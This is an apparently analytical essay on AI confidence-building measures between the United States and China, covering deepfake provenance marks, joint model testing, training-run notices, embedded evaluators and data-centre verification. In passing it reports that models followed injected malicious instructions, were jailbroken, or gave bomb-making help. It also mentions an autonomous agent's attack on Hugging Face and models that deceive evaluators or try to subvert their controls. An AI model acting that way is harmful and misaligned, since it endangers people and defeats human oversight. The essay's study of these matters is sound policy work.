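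Neither set of rules will stop a hostile intelligence service. The EU exempts military systems, and the Chinese rules deal with online services rather than the armed forces. But the rules should reduce the number of fakes from people who only want views, leaving government analysts with fewer clips to check in a crisis.

China's mandatory standard for provenance marks has its own format for hidden labels, so a European platform that looks only for C2PA manifests could miss a properly marked Chinese video. As a modest confidence-building measure, Washington, Brussels and Beijing could tell one another how to read the marks their companies use.

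### Should states mark their own content?

Shoker and colleagues expect developers to apply provenance marks unevenly, so they suggest that states commit, even unilaterally, to using them in their own diplomatic and security activities. A government's signed messages can be verified even if its rival doesn't sign its own, as long as the rival checks the signatures.

The commitment has to be nearly complete to be worth much. Suppose that a video of a president appears online and Beijing initially gives it a 50% chance of being genuine. If the president's office signs 30% of its videos, the lack of a signature lowers the chance only to

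(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

If the office signs 99% of its statements, the chance falls to about 1%. This assumes that Beijing looks for the signed original and that forgers can't sign. A government should therefore choose a short list of offices and subjects, such as the head of state on alerts, troop movements and ceasefires, and sign every statement that falls under it.

A promise to mark everything a state produces would fail because states value deniability, but a promise to mark only official messages is much less vulnerable to this problem. Shoker and colleagues concede that governments often choose methods that are hard to trace, so that they can act against a rival without open war, and might use generative AI for the same reason. No government will sign a covert forgery. But it can continue its covert operations and still sign its public statements, and it has good reason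 to, because its own forces and citizens also need to know which orders are real.

A government that signs a threat can't later dismiss it as a deepfake, so it has less room to retreat. That makes the threat more credible, which may be dangerous, but signing also makes assurances more credible, such as a statement that an exercise has ended.

A harder problem is that signatures could give governments a new excuse to dismiss genuine evidence. A president's office that signs everything it releases could disown a genuine leaked recording by pointing out that it has no signature. Videos of an attack that soldiers and civilians film on their phones may also be unsigned. Governments that adopt the practice should state that a missing signature is a reason to doubt a supposed official statement, but not anyone else's evidence.

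Hackers could also steal a ministry's signing key, which would make their fake more convincing than any unsigned video. The Qatari case is a reason to keep the key on equipment separate from the website that publishes the messages. The ministry could revoke a stolen key, but its rival might not notice for hours, so a signed message that seemed to announce a war would still justify a hotline call to check whether it was real.

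Current practice falls well short of the proposal. *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (Willis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump posted an AI-generated video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway. *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the White House posted AI-generated videos about the Iran war, some of which mixed footage of real airstrikes with popular video effects. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but its report also suggests that people in Beijing are watching what American officials post.

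Nobody is likely to mistake a synthetic scene of soldiers at prayer for an attack, but such posts could lead foreign analysts to expect synthetic military scenes from a president's own account. They would then have to decide how to interpret a more alarming one. Labels would help if they remained visible. Adobe's labels for AI content sometimes fail to appear even on the Pentagon's own site for military photographs and video, according to Particle.news' *DHS Confirms AI Video Use as White House Post Highlights Gaps*. The US government could fix that site without anyone else's agreement.

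## Can rivals test models and rehearse crises together?

There is no public record of the United States and China testing an AI model together. They could probably test their models' reliability together with little risk to either side, but joint tests of biological or hacking ability would reveal far more. Allied governments and competing American companies have already run joint tests, and their experience shows what rivals would have to agree on first.

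### Testing a rival's model without its help

Rivals can test each other's open-weight models without trusting each other, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models. DeepSeek's models lagged the American ones most in software engineering and cybersecurity. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

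These results are useful to anyone deciding whether to use DeepSeek, but they did little to build confidence between the two governments. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even if every number was right, officials in Beijing could fairly read the report as advertising.

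CAISI has since tested later Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Chinese researchers test American models too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of models from both countries and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". But access is uneven, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on their own servers and don't offer them in China. A Chinese institute therefore can't study the inner workings of GPT-6 Astra the way an American institute can study those of a DeepSeek model.

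### Why three allies got different scores

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore used similar prompts to give Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. Singapore's institute found that the model solved 89.9% of them, while the American institute found that it solved 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

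Chance can't explain a gap of that size. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the typical chance variation in its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The maths test has 1,319 questions, so the score of a model that answers 95% of them correctly would typically vary by about 0.6 percentage points by chance, but the two institutes' scores differed by 6.5 points. If the institutes had been American and Chinese, each might have suspected the other of rigging the result.

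The three institutes exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The first score had made the model look nearly three times as error-prone as it was. If CAISI made a similar mistake when testing a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek would need CAISI's logs to find it.

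The American and British institutes got different scores on a reading test because they prompted the model differently. The American institute wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. The British institute gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Neither approach was wrong, so debugging could not have removed the difference. A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tries, so rivals would need to agree on how much effort to make as well as which questions to ask.

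The network has published two more exercises since then.

| | First, late 2024 | Second, early 2025 | Third, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and multilingual ability | Harmful requests in ten languages | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Open and closed models, which the report does not name |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and United Kingdom |

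*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Safeguards in other languages, including Mandarin, were usually a little weaker than in English, though within about 10 to 15%. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

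Agents did much worse in the third exercise. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. A few combinations of model and type of risk reached 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational tests, though the tasks and models had changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The institutes also used language models to grade the agents' behaviour, but these grades differed from human graders' in 23% to 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient. American and Chinese testers would therefore need human graders from both countries, at least for disputed cases.

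In the hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A rival that saw only the final score could not tell whether a low score was due to a weak model or to faults in the test machines.

These exercises take place among friendly governments. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. China isn't a member, and the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises don't include the United States.

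Even among friendly countries, some members have much more control over joint tests than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Kenya could accept that arrangement, but a Chinese institute that translated prompts while Americans ran the tests would learn only what the Americans reported. In a joint test between rivals, both sides would therefore have to run the model.

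### When competitors open their models to each other

OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the governments in June and July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some of the outside filters that would have blocked the tests. This required some trust, because a competitor could have used the access to collect embarrassing examples.

Anthropic had an agent based on Claude Opus 4 play the user in long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models. Another copy of Claude graded the results, usually without being told which model it was grading. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with improvised bombs and attacks on sporting events, often after a simple request, though the agent had first given the models instructions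 that encouraged cooperation. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they refused up to 70% of questions meant to catch false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models refused fewer and got more wrong. Claude was easier to jailbreak than o3, but slightly better at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

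The most believable results are those that favour the competitor, such as Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3. The others need more careful interpretation, and both companies declined to rank the models precisely. OpenAI's staff developed some of their attacks on OpenAI's own models and then reused them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning.

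Three features of the exchange would suit governments. Each company chose its own tests, so neither could steer the other away from a weakness. The companies shared their results with each other before publishing, to reduce the risk of serious misunderstanding. They also kept testing separate from their other dealings. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, reportedly because OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. The American and Soviet navies similarly continued their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

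But the companies risked little, because every model they tested was already on sale and OpenAI left out GPT-5, which it released in August. Both companies are also in San Francisco and subject to the same courts, which gives each some protection if the other misuses its access. A Chinese developer that gave an American institute special access would not have that protection.

### What can rivals share safely?

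Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then compare four kinds of work. They consider shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, relatively safe because the parties mostly write down what they already know. Research on verification is also relatively safe because it confirms claims that someone has already made, though inspectors could learn other secrets in the process. They are more worried about shared infrastructure and evaluations. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get the best performance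 out of it, and the methods for doing that also make the model more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the idea into their products.

The Cold War offers a good precedent for sharing safety technology between rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early designs were simple enough to describe without revealing much about the weapons, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

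The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects with China is on the safer side of the ranking because it is closer to sharing protocols than to testing a model together. The two governments have not announced any result. They could start with public documents, such as the network's first guidance on good testing practice, completed in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, keep logs and find bugs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Chinese officials could say where their own practice differs.

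### Biology, hacking and reliability

Bucknall and colleagues' ranking is a useful start, but its "evaluations" category is too broad. They acknowledge that the risk depends on the subject, and it seems to vary more between subjects than between their four kinds of work.

| Subject | What rivals could share | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Procedures, overall scores | The steps a would-be weapon-maker needs help with |
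| Hacking | Tests on public challenges or purpose-built software | Unrepaired flaws, methods for getting more out of a model |
| Reliability | Questions, answers, scoring rules | Little, if the material is invented |

Biology and chemistry are the hardest areas for rivals to test together. CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Models answered about half of them correctly, and the best about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models still answered most of the questions they classified as risky.

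Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. If it gave them to a Chinese institute, it could no longer trust Chinese models' scores. A full set of such questions also shows what experts think a novice needs to know. In a paper that UK AISI describes, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber data.

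Secure test environments that keep the test data private may offer a way around this, and Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of them. Such an environment could run the American questions on a Chinese model and release only the score. But both governments would have to trust it, and neither is likely to trust one that the other built.

Hacking tests range from harmless to very sensitive. A Chinese observer at OpenAI's tests of Astra would have learned a working attack on a widely used browser. The network's hacking tests carried no such risk, because the British, Australian and EU teams used public practice challenges and open models. But results on those challenges reveal little about a model that can break into real browsers. A compromise would be to write new software for the test and plant flaws in it. The testers would learn how good the model is without learning how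 to attack anything that people use, although some of the methods might also work on real software.

Reliability is the best thing to test first. American and Chinese teams could write fictional intelligence reports about a border crisis, in English and Chinese, and ask models to summarise them. They would count false statements and check whether a model gives the same advice when asked again. Models in the nuclear benchmark often failed to do so. Each team could run its own country's models and repeat the other team's tests on open-weight models. The tests would not require real intelligence or weapons data.

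One objection is that a more reliable model is also more useful to a military. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment, and an army might adopt a model it would otherwise have distrusted. Permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons, had a similar effect because they made it safer for a government to keep weapons ready for use. Reducing errors that could start a war still seems worth this risk, because a false report in Beijing of missile movements endangers Washington as well.

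### Rehearsing a crisis

The best-known exercise among allies is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia holds every year. Teams defend the networks of a fictional country against live attacks from another team. More than 2,000 people from 32 countries took part in 2022. Shoker and colleagues suggest adding foundation models to the exercise, which would let defenders practise against an intruder that might be an AI agent acting without anyone's orders.

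Rivals could not copy Locked Shields, because each would be showing the other how it defends itself. A table-top exercise reveals less. The players hear about an unfolding crisis and explain what they would do. Shoker and colleagues argue that such exercises can show rivals how each other's emergency procedures work and uncover dangers nobody had considered. They also warn that where trust is low, even a simulation can be hard to organise.

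Published accounts of Americans and Chinese rehearsing an AI crisis together are hard to find. Unofficial talks are much more common. Western and Chinese scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, they recommended research on verification. Unofficial participants can speak freely because they don't bind their governments and often won't be quoted. But any lessons from a private exercise may never reach the officials who would handle a real crisis.

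A useful exercise could follow the attack on Hugging Face but change the victim to a Chinese ministry.

1. The Chinese players find an autonomous agent in the ministry's network and trace it to American servers. They decide whom to call, and the organisers time how long it takes.
2. The American players don't yet know which company is responsible. They have to decide what to say in the meantime.
3. A fake recording of an American general claiming credit for the attack spreads online.
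4. An American company admits that the agent was its own and offers its logs. The Chinese players say what evidence would convince them, and the Americans say whether they would hand it over.
5. The two sides swap roles and play the crisis again.

The governments would probably learn the most from the fourth step. They can agree in general that an explanation needs evidence and then discover that the Americans won't release the logs the Chinese consider essential. It is much better to discover this during a rehearsal than during a real crisis.

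A player may also lie about how his government would react, to make it look tougher or calmer than it is. Timings and procedures are harder to fake than attitudes, especially if the same officials later have to use the real incident channel. Players might also learn where the other side hesitates and exploit this in a real crisis. Using two invented countries reduces that risk but makes the answers less informative about Washington and Beijing.

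### Sharing the requests a model should refuse

Shoker and colleagues propose that developers share collections of dangerous requests, so that they can train every model to refuse them and measure refusals in the same way. Small developers would benefit most, since they can't afford large teams of outside experts. If one company's model refuses to help a terrorist, he can try another's, so each country is safer if its rival's developers have good collections.

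Joint testing already happens for ordinary crimes. The network published the prompts from its second exercise, which cover violent crime, money laundering, privacy and jailbreaks, and a Chinese developer can download them today. Some of the prompts came from a Japanese research institute, and others from Meta and the industry group MLCommons.

Publication weakens the prompts as a test, however. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests it has never seen, but its developer has trained it on half of the test. It will refuse nearly all of the familiar half, so its score will be about

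0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%.

Rivals could avoid this by sharing one part of a collection for training and keeping a similar part secret for testing. A much higher score on the shared part would also show that the model had memorised it.

The two countries would have to agree on what to include in the collection. Chinese rules require models to refuse many political questions as well as dangerous ones, and American developers would not accept the political ones. The countries should disagree less about questions on nerve agents and stolen bank details.

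The law is a serious obstacle to joint testing that involves weapons. American arms-export rules restrict technical data about items on a government list, and giving such data to a foreign citizen can count as an export even within the United States. A company would need a licence to share controlled data with a Chinese developer, and American policy is to refuse such licences for China. Information that is already public is generally exempt.

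Shoker and colleagues describe the datasets they have in mind as public but sometimes hard to find, so gathering the information in one place would save a weapon-maker some work. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing only the requests and a short reason for refusing each one. Even the requests might be too revealing in biology, where knowing what to ask is a large part of the difficulty.

Refusals also work only for dangers people already know about. If a future model devises a new toxic compound, no list will contain the request for it. Shoker and colleagues think developers should try sharing now, while the datasets hold only public information, because sharing could become riskier if models begin to make such discoveries themselves. They doubt access to data will be enough to attract the United States and China, which have plenty of their own.

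## Could states announce and inspect AI development as they did troop exercises?

States could start announcing large AI training runs fairly soon, and two American companies have already let outside observers into their laboratories. Inspection is further off, because engineers are still working out how to check what a data centre is doing without learning its secrets. For troop exercises, the 1986 Stockholm Document combined advance notice, invited observers, and inspections that the host could not refuse.

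### Notice of a training run

A notice could name the developer, the start date and the approximate amount of computing power. Some governments have collected this information at home, under rules that did not require sharing it with foreign governments. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on training above 10²⁶ operations, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

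Notices of training runs would be more useful for correcting a rival's estimates than for warning of an attack. If Beijing hears regularly about American training runs, it has less reason to imagine a secret one that is about to change the balance of power. Notice of a troop exercise can warn of an attack because the troops can cross a border the same day, whereas a training run lasts for weeks and produces a file that someone still has to put to use.

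Beijing would also need some way to spot an undeclared run, and size helps a little. Say that a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A site with that many chips draws well over 100 megawatts and is visible by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also cautiously assumes that developers will be able to spread one training run over many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency.

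Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less of it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

10²⁶ × (1/2)^(24/8) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

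in two years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. The threshold would already have missed DeepSeek's V3.

Recent evidence from Anthropic makes the problem look worse, because a foreign analyst who counted only computing operations would have missed an acceleration in the company's benchmark scores. METR spent 11 weeks examining research there and found that the scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research.

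The models behind that acceleration were also unreleased. Three of them finished training between July and October, so notice given only at public release would come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that safety tests just before release also come too late, since they could not have caught the problem that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It would be better for developers to give notice on the day they start using a model inside the company.

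A narrower measure, modelled on the missile-launch notices of 1988, might help more. Before a large test of hacking agents, a developer could give the dates and server names to its national response team, which would check them only if a foreign victim asked. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and they might have learned from such a register whose test it was. The register would not help if the agents left traces only of rented or stolen machines.

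### Observers inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors, each with different terms.

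| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff the team can interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
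| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise, and this conclusion seems right based on the published terms.

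Inspections with limited access can still be useful if observers can say what they did not see. Foreign officers who observed Cold War exercises also followed a programme the host had arranged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to disclose such gaps as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

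METR used a similar right in November. Its study of Anthropic's research began before the September pledge, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the evidence could show others how to go faster.

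METR still published conclusions that were partly unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Beijing probably wouldn't trust METR much, at least at first. A Soviet officer at a NATO exercise reported to Moscow, whereas METR is an American organisation whose access depends on American companies. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, would be even harder to trust, because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going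 rogue*. An evaluator embedded at an AI company also can't tell Beijing what the Pentagon does with a model.

China has no equivalent that Washington could rely on. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, in The Indian Express, that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. China's latest safety framework names some of the dangers that worry Amodei, including models that deceive evaluators or escape from tests. But the framework is only guidance, and American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese regulator's word for its findings.

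Embedded evaluators could be more useful to a foreign government after an accident. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, their three researchers had six days on site in total. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this admission comes from the researchers' own report. Evaluators who already worked in the building would know the systems and might confirm within a day that a set of logs was genuine. The Chinese government could still doubt them, but it would not have to rely on the company's word alone.

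### Checking what a data centre is doing

Inspectors would probably start with the chips, since hardware is easier to monitor than software. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives two examples of what an inspector might want to check: that a group of chips is only serving users and not training a new model, or that the model in use is the version that passed certain tests. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic about such checks.

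| Method | What an inspector could learn | What else it might expose | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large sites are and roughly how much power they use | Little that is still secret | In use |
| Sensors on the chips' power supply | Whether the chips are probably training or serving | When a site is busy | Laboratory tests |
| Fingerprints of network traffic, with spot checks | Whether the work matches the declaration | The amount and timing of traffic, and possibly the model | Early pilots |
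| Visits by inspectors | The number of chips and how they are connected | Layout, security and staff | Familiar from arms control, untried for AI |

Power sensors might be able to tell training from serving because the two draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) presents recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, during training, serving and unrelated computing. They include training hidden inside declared serving, the deception an inspector would worry about most. The test covered only one type of chip and doesn't show that the method would work in a data center with 100,000 of them.

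Spot checks could reveal more. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. Such a check would work roughly as follows.

1. A device on the data centre's outside connection computes a hash of everything that passes through.
2. The operator keeps the traffic and declares which model produced it.
3. Inspectors choose some records at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust reruns the declared model on the same inputs and compares the results with the hashes.

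*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do the first step for a whole data centre at once. The inspectors would not need to rerun much. If a share f of the records is false and they check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This assumes that the device monitors all the traffic, so a second cable or building outside its coverage would defeat the scheme. A state can show what a declared site is doing much more easily than it can prove that it has no other sites.

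Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose hardware in each data centre and running the sensitive comparisons in a separate data centre that both sides have checked. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of varying maturity that need more research and testing. Chinese and Western researchers wrote that paper together, which is encouraging in itself.

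Most of this work is designed for stricter agreements than a confidence-building measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, drafts a treaty that would cap the size of training runs and check chips through visits and measurements of power, heat and network activity. If a state hid a run under such a treaty, it could gain a decisive lead over rivals that had stopped. Inspectors who only check whether a notice is accurate can tolerate more error, so states could begin with cruder instruments.

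States have a good precedent for testing inspection methods together before any agreement depends on the results. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments. American and Chinese engineers could make a similar comparison using a rack of older chips running an open-weight model, which would put no secrets at risk.

### When the check itself is dangerous

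Why would a state with nothing to hide refuse an inspection? Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman answered this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An inspection has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but whatever it reveals can also help the other side win a war. Their formal model is more elaborate, but the central condition is simple. Let d be the least transparency that would detect cheating, and s the most that the inspected state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

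d ≤ s.

If d is larger, two states that would both honour the agreement still can't sign it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had to open its sites to prove it had given up its banned weapons, and American intelligence agencies used the UN inspections to spy on the security services that protected him.

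Inspection is especially risky for model weights because anyone who copies them has the model, whereas a tank stays with its owner after a foreign officer has counted it. The safe level of transparency for weights is therefore close to zero. But checking them can also require very little transparency. A hash can show that the running model is the one evaluators tested, without revealing the weights. Better instruments lower d, the level of transparency needed for verification, which is the strongest reason to fund the research now.

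Anthropic's redactions are a commercial example of the same trade-off. Anthropic addressed it by showing METR the evidence and letting METR publish the conclusions. Two governments could use an intermediary in the same way, if they could find one that both trusted.

Military uses of AI are much harder to inspect. A rival could use even a power sensor to detect when an army's data centre suddenly became busy, which might be the first sign of an operation. An inspector who examines a drone's software learns how to defeat the drone, and the owner can install different software the next day. Harack and colleagues rate the ability to verify rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years of work.

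The Stockholm rules avoided a similar difficulty by letting host states keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive places. This was tolerable because an army preparing to invade has to leave its barracks, and inspectors could see it once it did. AI work stays inside the building, so inspectors kept outside would not see it. Any early agreement would probably have to exempt military data centres, and so would not address each side's worst fears about the other. A civilian arrangement could still reduce the risk that one side mistakes a commercial project for a military one.

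### Promises that nobody can check

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so China's commitment was the new part. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested using the joint affirmation as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI.

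The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and vaguer. Bessent told CNBC that humans should take part in "any military decisions", but he also spoke of "major" operations, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A promise covering "any" decision would forbid something that navies rely on, because warships in many navies, including the American, carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

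No written statement specifies which version the two leaders meant. The governments also haven't explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording, and an inspector could not easily distinguish that officer from one who considers each recommendation before approving it.

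Earlier promises of this kind have a mixed record. In 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither country could check that the other had complied, and either could have re-aimed its missiles quickly, so the promise was mostly a gesture of goodwill. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much worse. It had no inspections, and after signing it, the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

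The gain from cheating explains much of the difference. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons would be useful and that nobody would find out. A government gains little by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war, because its leaders would give up control and could die from the machine's mistake. The 2024 statement is therefore fairly believable without inspection, though a country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack would be more tempted to cheat. In conventional war, a force that acts without waiting for a human may win because it is faster, and Liao says the Chinese military has sought to use AI for speed. The American armed forces have the same incentive. The 2026 understanding needs checking more than the 2024 statement, and is harder to check.

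A declaration without verification can still affect the government that makes it. Officers and engineers can cite it when someone proposes to remove a human from a decision, and they can refuse to buy a system that violates it. The declaration also gives the other government a standing reason to ask questions. An American negotiator can ask which Chinese officers must approve a nuclear launch and what they see on their screens, and he would learn something even from an evasive answer.

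These effects depend on people knowing what their leaders promised. A Chinese colonel can't cite a conversation that an American official described on television. The United States and China could solve this problem without inspections by publishing the same one-sentence promise in both languages, with a definition of "major military operation."

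## What changes when the developers are private companies?

The governments that signed the Cold War agreements owned the ships and missiles those agreements covered. Private companies own most of the leading foundation models, so governments have to make promises about systems they don't control. This makes confidence-building measures slower and less dependable, but most of the obstacles have workable remedies. Export controls and open-weight models are probably the hardest to deal with. Antitrust law is a fairly small obstacle to sharing news of an accident, though it gets a lot of attention in Washington.

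### Governments may not know what happened

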